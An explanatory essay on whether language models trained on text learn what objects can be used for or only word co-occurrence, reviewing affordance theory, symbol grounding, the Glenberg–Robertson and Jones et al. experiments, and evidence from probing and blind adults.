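# Do language models learn what objects can be used for, or only which words occur together?

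## Affordances, functions and what word statistics record

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for someone. A person can use a coin to buy bread. They can also use it to turn a slotted screw, because its edge fits the slot and its metal does not bend under the force. Psychologists have studied for decades how people and animals notice affordances. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly from text, without handling a coin or a screw, yet they answer questions about what one can do with either. Researchers disagree about whether these models have learned what objects can be used for or only which words occur together.

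We need three terms to describe what the coin can be used for. Its *design function* is what its makers made it for, which is to serve as money. Its *conventional use* is what people in a community normally do with it, including spending it and tossing it to decide who goes first. Turning a screw is an affordance of the coin, but it is neither a design function nor a conventional use, because mints don't make coins for that purpose and most people would look for a screwdriver. It would still be an affordance if nobody had ever thought of it.

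A screwdriver's affordances, its function and what word statistics record about it nearly coincide, so they are easy to confuse. With other objects they can differ. Chopsticks are made for eating but also work as skewers or drumsticks, and a bowl, a jam jar, a shoe or a safety helmet can each scoop water from a brook. Both examples come from *Impaired Affordance Perception as the Basis of Tool Use Deficiency*, a study of Alzheimer's disease. German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007) describe the opposite case, in which objects with different functions have the same affordances. An ashtray and a soup bowl can be so alike in shape and material that they afford exactly the same activities, so telling which is which requires information about the people who made and use them. The philosopher John Searle, whose account of functions is the subject of *Screwdriver Philosophy*, goes further and holds that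 nothing is a screwdriver apart from people who make it, use it or regard it as one. That seems right about the function but would be wrong about the affordance, since nobody's opinion affects whether the blade turns the screw.

### An affordance is relative to a body

The noun "affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, he defines the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". These include harms, so the brink of a cliff affords falling off.

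Gibson's main example is the seat. A surface that is horizontal, flat, extended and rigid will support an animal, and if it is also knee-high a person can sit on it. These properties have to be measured relative to the animal. Knee height differs between a child and an adult, and a surface must be rigid enough to bear the particular animal's weight. A chair therefore lets a person sit but not an elephant, as Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) remark in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*. Similarly, a hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. We also can't fully answer whether a coin can turn a screw without specifying the hand and the screw, because the person needs fingers to pinch the coin and enough strength to turn it, and the screw must not be too tight.

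Gibson also held that an affordance does not change with what a person wants. A postbox affords mailing a letter even for someone with no letter to send. But it does so only in a community with a postal system, so the line between affordance and convention is not perfectly sharp. Paying with a coin also depends on a community, while turning a screw with one does not.

Gibson also claimed that people can perceive an object's uses without naming it. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and a person can see what it is good for whatever they call it. He thought that the light reaching the eye carries enough information for this. A language model trained only on text, by contrast, has the names of objects but none of this visual information.

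### From counting words to predicting them

Such a model has a record of which words people put near which others. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words with similar neighbors tend to have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word finds it in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, where "spinach" and "chard" also appear, and concludes that ongchoi is a leafy green. The reader has learned from text alone that ongchoi can be eaten, so word statistics can carry information about at least some affordances.

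The simplest model of this kind just counts. It goes through every occurrence of "coin" in a large body of text and tallies the words that stand within, say, four words on either side. Here is a toy table for four objects and three actions, with invented counts:

| | spend | tighten | scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| banknote | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| screwdriver | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| wrench | 0 | 10 | 0 |

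Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows: multiply the rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together. The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squares. For "coin" that is √(144 + 0 + 25) = 13, and for "banknote" it is 8. So

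cosine(coin, banknote) = (12 × 8 + 0 × 0 + 5 × 0) / (13 × 8) = 96 / 104 ≈ 0.92

Because counts are never negative, the cosine here runs from 0 to 1. It is 30/130, or about 0.23, for "coin" and "screwdriver", and 80/100, or 0.80, for "screwdriver" and "wrench". Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps frequent words from looking similar to everything. Real counts also give sensible results. Using Wikipedia counts for three context words, Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

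As a guide to what people do with money, the toy figures are fine. As a guide to slotted screws they are nearly backwards. The banknote, the coin's closest neighbor, cannot turn a screw at all. The wrench sits close to the screwdriver and has no blade to fit the slot, while the coin, which does fit, sits far from the screwdriver. The reason is that people mostly write about what they normally do, so the table is largely a record of conventional use. (The zero under "tighten" exaggerates. Some instructions for opening a battery compartment do tell the reader to use a coin.)

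Later methods predict which words occur together instead of counting them. Word2vec, a program from 2013, starts by giving every word a random vector. Each time "apricot" appears near "jam", the program moves their vectors closer together and moves "apricot" away from a few randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". Jurafsky and Martin note that this procedure implicitly optimizes a function of the same count table, so it still uses the same information.

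A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by assigning a probability to every possible token based on all the text before it. In an example from the 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin), the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the network's weights to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model also computes a new vector for a word in each context, so "coin" can have different vectors beside "purse" and beside "screw", whereas word2vec uses the same vector for both.

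Researchers can use this prediction to calculate a token's *surprisal*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds a bit. Tokens often do not line up with words, as Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues point out in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, so researchers have to decide how to combine their surprisals. Adding them is the natural choice for a whole word. If a word's first token has probability 1/4 and its second has probability 1/2 given the first, the word has a surprisal of 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

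Jones and colleagues use surprisal to compare sentences in which a man with wet feet dries them with his shirt or with his glasses. If a model has learned what the objects afford, surprisal should be higher for the glasses. Rare words have high surprisal in any sentence, so the researchers control for word frequency. A model that processes text from left to right may also reach the object before the action, so they take a second measurement that includes the words after the object. These controls leave a more serious problem, because surprisal depends on the model's estimate of what people are likely to write. "He tightened the screw with a banknote" is improbable both because it would not work and because hardly anybody writes such a sentence, and surprisal cannot separate these two reasons.

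### Three rules that the same training could produce

Whether models learn what objects can be used for or only which words occur together is too coarse a choice, because it runs together the training signal and the rule that a model learns from it. Take "The square root of 4 is", which Jurafsky and Martin give as a sentence from which a model could learn some mathematics. A model can make "2" more probable by storing that answer. It can also do so by learning how to take square roots. On this sentence the two are indistinguishable, and only a case missing from the training text, perhaps the square root of 7,396, would show which one the model had learned. (For current chatbots, next-word prediction on ordinary text is not even the whole signal. Later stages train them on instructions, on human preferences and on reasoning problems with checkable answers.)

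There is some direct evidence that a model trained on word co-occurrence can learn more than co-occurrence. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports on models trained on speech to children, in which a word could appear both as a token for something in the surroundings and as a token in what somebody said. The researchers counted how often the two forms fell within the same stretch of 512 tokens, then checked at successive points in training how well those counts explained the models' skill at using the surroundings to predict the word. In Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, the counts explained the skill early on but explained it less well as the skill kept improving. In LSTMs, an older type, the counts explained the skill increasingly well, but the skill hardly grew. The study tested matching words to a described scene,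 not working out what objects can be used for, and the weaker fit to counts in Transformers does not show what the models relied on instead.

For uses of objects, at least three learned rules are possible.

*Recall* means giving a use that is stored with the object's name. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers "cutting" for "knife" without using any information about edges. Their test, *AFFORDANCE20Q*, hides the object's identity.

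In *similarity transfer*, a model infers an object's uses from those of other objects whose names appear in similar contexts. A warm thermos could press the wrinkles out of a skirt, but hardly any text mentions that use. According to Jones and colleagues, a model could infer it this way only if "warm thermos" occurred in contexts similar enough to those of "iron".

*Property inference* works out a use from shape, material, size and parts, whatever the object is called. Anything with a sharp rigid edge cuts.

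In people, recall and property inference can fail separately. In *What and How*, Hodges, Spatt and Patterson (1999) tested two patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of what things are. Both did badly at identifying real objects and their functions, yet chose and used unfamiliar tools flawlessly. A third patient, with damage to a different part of the brain, had nearly normal knowledge of what the same objects were for but chose the unfamiliar tools poorly. Three patients are few, but each ability was impaired while the other was largely spared, as one would expect if the two are separate. When the patients with dementia tried to work out the use of real objects by mechanical reasoning, they were often wrong. That fits the examples of the ashtray and the soup bowl, in which an object's structure shows what it can do but isn't enough to show what it is for.

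The three rules make different predictions for a screwdriver, a coin, and an object that a tester describes without naming, say a rigid metal disc two centimeters across with an edge slightly thinner than the slot:

| Learned rule | Screwdriver | Coin | Unnamed disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | succeeds | succeeds only if the training text mentions this use | fails, unless the model guesses "coin" |
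| Similarity transfer | succeeds | probably fails, since "coin" keeps company with money | uneven, varying with the wording |
| Property inference | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The screwdriver can't distinguish between the rules, because they all give the right answer. The coin is a better test, but people write about this trick, so a model could recall the answer. The disc seems the best test of the three, though a model might classify a two-centimeter metal disc as probably a coin and still rely on recall. Similarity transfer may also partly work on the disc, because words in its description, such as "metal" and "thin edge", have neighbors of their own. It should do badly on small changes that reverse the answer, such as making the disc thicker than the slot or making the coin out of chocolate. The wording barely changes, but a model that infers from properties should switch from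 yes to no.

### Three views and what would separate them

One view is that text alone cannot teach what objects can be used for, because it relates words only to other words. A second is that text is enough, since people write about a physical world and a model that predicts their writing well must learn much of that world's structure. A third view is that models repeat the uses people have written down but do not find new ones. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) leans toward the third view when it attributes models' knowledge of affordances mostly to people talking about uses in the training text.

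If text contains enough information to learn what objects can be used for, a text-only model should do well on objects that are described but not named, and it should change its answer when a relevant property changes. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, should also detect an object's size or material, though this would not prove that the model uses those properties to work out what the object can do. If models only repeat known uses, their scores should drop when a tester hides the object's name or asks about a use that nobody has recorded.

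A drop of that kind would also fit the view that text cannot teach affordances, so it does not distinguish between the two skeptical views. Adding images might distinguish them. Pictures or a robot's experience should help with new uses if what models lack is contact with things, but pictures may help little if models rely on stored uses, because a model can recognize the coin in the photograph and then recall what coins are for.

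Changing the user's body tests something different. The use stored with an object's name is usually its use for an ordinary adult, so a model that has only the stored use will still suggest a chair as a seat for an elephant.

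## The view that text alone cannot teach what objects afford

The argument that text alone cannot teach anyone what a coin or a chair is good for is older than language models. It began as an argument about how words get meaning. Psychologists then predicted from it that a model that has only learned which words go together will not distinguish between drying wet feet with a shirt and drying them with a pair of glasses. Researchers tested this prediction on the same set of sentences in 2000 and 2022 and got different results.

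### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters that the learner can't read. This is very hard but possible for a person who already speaks another language. People have deciphered ancient scripts with little more to go on, helped by their own language and by guesses about what the writers were likely to be writing about. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language. He adds in a footnote that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help, which matters here because the text a language model learns from is much more like a literature than a dictionary.

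The learner lacks *grounding*, a link between a word and the things, perceptions or actions it is about, beyond its links to other words. Harnad proposes that a basic stock of words has to get this link through the senses. A child learns to pick out horses and stripes by sight, and attaches the names to them. Someone who has learned both words this way, and is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognize a zebra on first meeting one. Harnad therefore accepts that people learn about objects from descriptions, but he thinks descriptions alone could not be enough. A text-only model may learn that coins are "thin" and "rigid" and that slots are "narrow", but on this view it has linked those words only to other words. Harnad has kept this position since chatbots appeared. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) writes that ChatGPT lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding".

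In another footnote, Harnad says that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. If a system can do everything we want with symbols alone, there is no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to it. He suspected that ungrounded systems would perform worse in places, especially in robotics and machine vision, but that guess is not part of the argument. He also wrote that neural networks escape the problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. But the networks he had in mind received sensory input. A text-only language model is a neural network that receives only symbols, so the dictionary argument still seems to apply to it.

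People still disagree about how much this matters. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether these models understand what they read and write.

### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the argument to language models. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding e means recovering i from it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A language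 model's training data contain a huge number of expressions but no intents, and Bender and Koller argue that no number of expressions alone is enough to learn which intents they convey.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the undersea cable. O knows no English but is extremely good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

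O may pass for B as long as A only wants to chat. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks what B thinks. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope. But it may have noticed that these words appear in the same sort of messages as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with praise. By similarity transfer, applied to whole messages, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A might well be satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A now needs to know what sticks can do, and O can't help. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

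The story supports two separate claims. The first is that O doesn't grasp what A means, which nearly follows from the setup, given the definition of meaning as a link to something outside language. The second is that O's advice will be useless, a prediction about behavior that depends on what O has read. O had only two people's conversations to learn from, whereas language models have had survival manuals. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which hiking guides cover at length. The chatbots may be recalling what they read, and their advice doesn't refute the claim about meaning, but it shows that a system could lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still answer many practical questions well.

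They do say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". The catapult seems a better model for such a test than the bear, because A has just invented it. But a thought experiment can't establish the result. *To Dissect an Octopus* says the scenarios invite the reader to reject the idea that O could pass.

### What people don't bother to write

A more practical worry is that text leaves out the facts a model would need. Jones and colleagues (2022) raise this worry as *reporting bias*, citing Gordon and Van Durme (2013). People often leave out an object's obvious features because anyone can see them. Hardly anybody writes that a coin is rigid or that a shirt is soft enough to wrap around a foot.

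Jones and colleagues give the example of clearing ice from a windshield. Most people have never tried to do it with a golf club or a ham sandwich, but everyone knows the golf club would work better. They learned from ordinary use that golf clubs are hard and sandwiches are soft. A text-only model would have to learn this from sentences about golf and lunch, whose writers had no reason to compare golf clubs with sandwiches.

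Reporting bias, unlike the dictionary argument, is a matter of degree. Text can reveal obvious facts indirectly, as when someone complains that a sandwich got squashed in a bag or that a golf club dented a car door. What others say also teaches people blind from birth a good deal about how things look. The bias is probably worst for properties that rarely lead to anything worth writing about, such as the exact thickness of a coin's edge, which determines whether the coin fits the slot of a screw.

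### Shirts, glasses and towels

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) propose the *indexical hypothesis* to explain how people understand sentences. Someone reading "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb" first connects "Jareb" and "the chair" to actual things or to memories of what such things look and feel like. The reader then works out what these things afford and, guided by the grammar, tries to combine the possible actions. If Jareb is a pet fish, this fails, though the grammar is fine and every word is familiar. The combined actions have to be possible for a body. For example, a person can sit while eating but not while jumping.

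On this account, people work out an object's uses as they read, from what they know of its physical nature, rather than looking them up. The account is therefore a version of property inference in which the properties come from perception and action. It explains why we can change our minds so quickly about what an object can be used for. Ordinary glasses are no good for drying feet, but an enormous pair carved out of sponge would work.

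Glenberg and Robertson contrasted this account with *latent semantic analysis* (LSA), a distributional model from the 1990s. LSA starts with a table of counts like the one for coins and wrenches, except that its columns stand for whole passages of text instead of neighboring words. The version they used covered 37,651 passages. A mathematical procedure then compresses each word's row to at most 419 numbers. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and LSA's developers had used the cosine between the vectors of successive sentences to measure how coherent a text is.

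The first experiment had 18 short scenarios. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel, depending on the version. The shirt is the *afforded* version because it would work but isn't what people normally use. The glasses, which wouldn't work, are the *nonafforded* version. The towel is the *related* version because it would work and is the usual choice. In another scenario, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and stuffs an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes. In a third, Mike protects his face from a freezing wind with a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask.

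The researchers built the scenarios so that LSA would give the afforded and nonafforded versions the same scores. They checked two cosines. One compared the whole sentence with the sentences that set the scene, and the other compared two key words, such as "face" and "newspaper". Then 24 students rated every version from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). These are the averages, with ratings from the students who judged sense before anything else:

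| Version | Cosine with the setting | Cosine between key words | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afforded (shirt) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Nonafforded (glasses) | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Related (towel) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.10 |

The students also rated how easily they could imagine each scene. Within each version of the sentences, these imagery ratings correlated with the ratings of sense at 0.90 or higher, whereas LSA's cosines did not correlate significantly with the imagery ratings. This pattern would be expected if people judge sense by imagining the action. But the same students gave both ratings, and a sentence may be easier to imagine because it makes sense.

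To rule out the possibility that matchbooks and glasses were just odd things to mention, a second experiment, with 40 new students, used each object in both a sensible and a nonsensical scenario. In one pair, Kate is cleaning up after a party and gets down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off either a floor tile, which is sensible, or a ceiling tile, which isn't. In another, she reaches up with her broom to get gum off a tile, so the ceiling tile is the sensible one. The sensible scenarios received an average rating of 5.34 and the nonsensical ones 2.25, while LSA's cosines were almost identical, at 0.31 and 0.30.

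The third experiment used nouns as verbs. "She booked the leg" is baffling if Lori has just banged her leg while looking for a textbook, but it makes sense if her table wobbles and there is a pile of hardcovers in the corner. When a familiar verb had a new meaning, as it does here, students gave the intended paraphrase 96 percent of the time after a story in which the action would work and 13 percent after one in which it wouldn't. LSA again scored the two kinds of story alike.

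#### Does this show that no text model could do it?

Glenberg and Robertson argue that text alone cannot teach what objects afford, because a system whose symbols have only an arbitrary relation to what they stand for cannot tell that a newspaper would cover a face better than a matchbook. If the system reasons from enough stored facts, it can find a path from almost anything to almost anything: a matchbook is cardboard, people recycle cardboard into newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face. Giving unlikely steps a low weight doesn't solve this, they say, because unlikely steps are sometimes right. For example, pushing half a pencil through a tennis ball ruins both but makes a usable spinner for a board game. If the system's codes are instead detailed enough to generate an image of a newspaper, they say, the codes are no longer arbitrary.

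That last step is a large concession. Training adjusts a language model's vectors to fit how people write about things, so they are not arbitrary labels. If some of them turn out to track size or rigidity, the argument may not apply to them, and one would have to look inside models to find out. The point about stored facts also seems weaker than they suggest. It shows that a blind search will turn up silly paths, but not that a program couldn't learn to recognize them.

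Curt Burgess replied in the same issue of the journal with *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). He had developed HAL, a similar model that Glenberg and Robertson also criticized. He argued that they held the models to a standard they did not apply to people, because they tested the models without first giving them appropriate experience. He also objected that LSA is a theory of how people represent meanings, and that judging a sentence requires a further process that works on those representations.

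The complaint about experience has two possible readings. If the missing experience is handling shirts and glasses, Burgess has more or less conceded the embodied view. If more or better text would be enough, he has made a prediction that someone could test on a larger model. The objection about processing looks stronger. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it can't represent who is using what on what. Replacing "shirt" with "glasses" changes one word in the average, and Glenberg and Robertson acknowledge that this forces the sentence cosines to be close. They answered that LSA's developers had themselves used these averages to model comprehension. That answer is fair, because LSA's supporters were making large claims at the time. *Latent semantic analysis (LSA), a disembodied learning machine, acquires human word meaning* (1999), for example, offers the model as a counterexample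 to the idea that humanlike knowledge requires a human body.

The experiments are good evidence against LSA as a theory of understanding, but much weaker evidence about what information text contains. The researchers chose sentences on which LSA's scores would match, so its failure was part of the design, and a model that made better use of the same text might still have passed.

### The same sentences in 2022

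Jones and colleagues gave the 18 scenarios to three such models. BERT and RoBERTa predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and each has about 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 predicts each word from the words before it. It has 175 billion parameters and learned from far more text (300 billion tokens, against 3.3 billion words for BERT).

For BERT and RoBERTa, the researchers hid the object and averaged the surprisal of its tokens given the rest of the text. They also calculated two cosines from BERT's vectors, to match the ones from LSA. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it reaches "glasses" before "to dry his feet", and the researchers used two measures for it. The first was the summed surprisal of the object's tokens given only the text before them. That text does contain a hint, because in this version the opening sentence says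 that Erik needed something to get dry. The second was the average surprisal over the object and the words after it.

For each measure, they tested whether the version of the sentence helped predict the measure's value, after allowing for how common the object's name is and for differences between scenarios. They fitted a statistical model with and without the version and compared the fits. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and it follows a chi-squared distribution if the version makes no difference. For GPT-3's surprisal at the object, the statistic was 9.125 (p = 0.003), so a gain this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. With the right-hand context, the statistic was 6.617 (p = 0.010). In both cases, surprisal was higher for objects like the glasses than for objects like the shirt.

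No measure from BERT or RoBERTa showed a difference between the shirt and the glasses. RoBERTa's surprisal and one of the BERT cosines did separate the towel from the shirt, as ordinary association would. GPT-3 showed a significant difference between shirt and glasses but none between towel and shirt. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may be using cues deeper than surface co-occurrence. They also accept that the result undermines the conclusion from 2000 that distributional information can't capture affordances.

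Their title nevertheless says that distributional semantics "still can't account for affordances". They based this claim on a second study, in which they asked students to rate how much sense the same sentences made and kept the data from 123 of them. Each student saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could compare the shirt with the glasses directly, as the students in 2000 could. The ratings still showed the same pattern as in 2000. They then asked whether GPT-3's surprisal could explain it.

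Surprisal at the object explained 13 percent of the variance in people's ratings (R² = 0.13). A simple label that says whether the sentence is afforded or nonafforded explained 34 percent (R² = 0.34). The paper's claim that GPT-3 accounts for "only one third" of the effect comes from dividing one by the other:

0.13 / 0.34 ≈ 0.38

The 38 percent is a ratio of two separate figures, so it doesn't measure how much of the 34 percent GPT-3 captures. Some of GPT-3's 13 percent may reflect differences among sentences of the same version, which the label doesn't explain. The overlap can't be more than 13 points, so 38 percent is an upper limit. A more direct check is to put surprisal into the statistical model first and see whether adding the label still improves it. The label does still help, with a chi-squared value of 36.8, compared with 45.7 when GPT-3's surprisal is left out. Surprisal therefore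 doesn't capture everything about affordances that people respond to.

### How much follows from this

Eighteen scenarios is a small sample, and Jones and colleagues say that BERT might show an effect on a larger one. They also mention several things besides a body that the models might lack, including innate concepts, a capacity for deliberate reasoning and a workspace for intermediate results. Current chatbots can write out intermediate steps before they answer, so if one failed the test today, a lack of deliberate reasoning or workspace would be a much less plausible explanation.

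A bigger problem is that the study compares people's ratings of how much sense a sentence makes with GPT-3's predictions of the next word. People's own guesses about that word might explain their ratings no better. Glenberg and Robertson thought it very unlikely that anyone would free-associate from "pillow" to "leaves", yet people readily accept a sweater full of leaves as a pillow. It would be fairer to ask the model for a rating from 1 to 7, or to test how well people's guesses about the next word explain the ratings.

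Glenberg and Cameron Jones, the first author of the 2022 study, put some of the items to models as questions and described the answers in *It takes a body to understand the world* (The Conversation, 2023). GPT-3 chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair. GPT-4 got all three right. They couldn't repeat the original analysis on GPT-4 because it did not output word probabilities at the time. They thought its success might come from earlier inputs, its greater size or the images in its training, so it isn't clear evidence about what text alone can teach.

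They also found that GPT-4 wrongly answered that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with the bottom cut off. The cup has become a tube, while the bulb, which was closed all around, has become a bowl. This is a good test because the answer depends on the objects' shapes and their names suggest the wrong answer, but it is only one question put to one model from 2023.

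Their view did not change. They write that without arms and hands GPT-3 can only "fake" affordances, when its training text included something similar, and that no model will understand language as people do without a humanlike body, senses and purposes. They may be right about understanding, but if a wrong answer shows that the model lacks a body and a right answer is a fake, then the model's answers cannot test their view.

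No one seems to have published a rerun of the 18 scenarios on models from 2024 to 2026. A rerun would now be hard to interpret because a newer model could recall the items. Glenberg and Robertson put their materials online in 2000, and the article in The Conversation gives three of the items with their answers.

The closest thing to a follow-up is *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025), which uses different sentences. Two of the researchers, Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen, also worked on the 2022 study. The team points out that the 2022 paper doesn't report how many scenarios GPT-3 ranked correctly, so the average could hide a lot of inconsistency. They add that the original items may make models look more capable than they are, because the shirt and the glasses are equally related to the rest of the story, so relying on relatedness never leads a model to favor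 the wrong answer. They therefore used sentence pairs in which relatedness and possibility conflict. In one pair, "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is strange but possible, while the same sentence with "brake" in place of "explorer" is impossible.

They tested 35 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. On the hardest pairs, every model was at or below chance, meaning it gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models were often worse than smaller ones, which counts against the hope that scale alone makes a model's word probabilities follow what is possible. But a brake can't hand out tickets because it isn't alive, which has little to do with its shape or material. The researchers also studied the knowledge that models use in prediction, not their ability to answer questions about it, and left out models with any training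 beyond prediction. The result may reflect the weakness of probability as a measure as much as what the models have learned.

*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests affordances more directly, using sentences from ordinary text and 15 classes of affordance. Language models showed limited reasoning about the uncommon ones. That fits the view that text can't teach affordances, but models also trained on images did not reliably capture them either, and a few training examples improved both kinds of model. If the language models mainly lacked perception, one would expect images to have helped more, though Glenberg could reply that seeing pictures of objects isn't the same as being able to handle them.

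The embodied view also makes a claim about people, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott, who also worked on the 2022 study, distinguishes between the claim that people simulate what they read and the claim that they must do so to understand it. Trott finds good evidence that simulation happens. After reading that someone hammered a nail into a wall, people are generally quicker to recognize a picture of a horizontal nail than of a vertical one. But simulation could be a by-product of understanding rather than a requirement for it.

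Researchers have to interfere with simulation to show that it is necessary. In a 2013 experiment, people who tapped their hands remembered arm-related words less well, and people who tapped their feet had more trouble with leg-related words. A 2022 study failed to replicate this. Trott concludes that there is only fairly weak evidence that simulation is necessary, but this doesn't show that it is unnecessary. Even if people need to simulate, a model might reach the same answers another way.

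Jones and colleagues report that Johns and Jones (2012) added perceptual norms, which are descriptions researchers collect from people of how things look and feel, to a distributional model. In Glenberg and Robertson's sentences, the similarity between verb and object was then highest for the related version, lower for the afforded one and lowest for the nonafforded one, the same order as in people's ratings. So LSA may well have lacked perceptual information, as proponents of the embodied view argue. But the model that succeeded had no body or senses and got this information from people's descriptions. The result doesn't show how much of the same information ordinary text already contains.

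## The view that text carries enough, and what probing finds inside models

The opposing view is that text carries enough because the people who write it live among objects and handle them. What they write therefore depends on how objects behave, even when they aren't trying to describe anything. Nobody has to write that wine glasses are brittle, because people write about wrapping them in newspaper before a move and sweeping up the pieces when they break. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) give similar examples in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*. If something shattered on the floor, it was probably rigid, and if someone plugged it in, it probably runs on electricity. They add that hardly anybody spells out such inferences. But a model may not need them spelled out if it sees the premise and the conclusion often enough in different sentences.

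In principle, training on prediction also favors models that learn physical properties. Suppose people write about a thousand objects and a thousand things that can happen to them, such as a fall or a flood. Storing the outcome of every combination takes a million entries. If ten properties determine all the outcomes, a model can instead store ten numbers for each object and ten for each event, or 20,000 in all. It can then also predict outcomes for combinations missing from its training text, such as a harmonica in a flood.

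This seems to be the best argument that models could infer properties from text alone, and it doesn't depend on whether they understand anything. But the ten numbers could stand for kinds of things, such as kitchenware or sports equipment, rather than for weight, hardness and so on, because the same things tend to happen to objects of one kind. A model also gains very little in training from learning a property that rarely changes what people write, which is still a problem in the case of the coin's edge.

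Records of which words appear near each other contain some information about where places are. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used word2vec and similar programs, which use only these records to give each word a single vector for all contexts. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from the average. On places left out of the fitting, the formula explained between 50 and 59 percent of the variance. Names of places farther east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those farther west were closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue".

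Even old, simple models also pick up at least some physical information from text. Barenholtz cites Grand and colleagues (2022), who took the direction from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" and found that other words' positions along it tracked people's ratings of size. The same method, with other pairs of opposites, worked for danger and temperature.

### What people blind from birth know

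People blind from birth are the closest human parallel to a text-only model. They can't see color and rarely touch animals such as rhinoceroses, so much of what they know about colors and about how these animals look must come from language.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind adults to sort Braille cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. Sighted adults did the same with printed cards. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for color.

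Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, their blind participants sorted bats with mammals by texture and with birds by shape. If blind people simply remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have known more about color than about shape or texture, because color is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people agreed much more on labels for their piles when they sorted by color than when they sorted by shape or texture.

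Inferring an object's properties from its kind goes wrong on exceptions. When sorting animals by skin, sighted people put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate group, but blind people did not. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, which summarizes these results, also reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. A text-only model that learned properties by kind would probably make a similar mistake about a chocolate coin.

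Ordinary text may even be misleading about color. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, concluded that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colors of animals. Writers tend to mention a color when it is unusual, so "green" appears with "banana" more often than one would expect. This is the reporting bias that Jones and colleagues worried about, and it seems to mislead some smaller language models.

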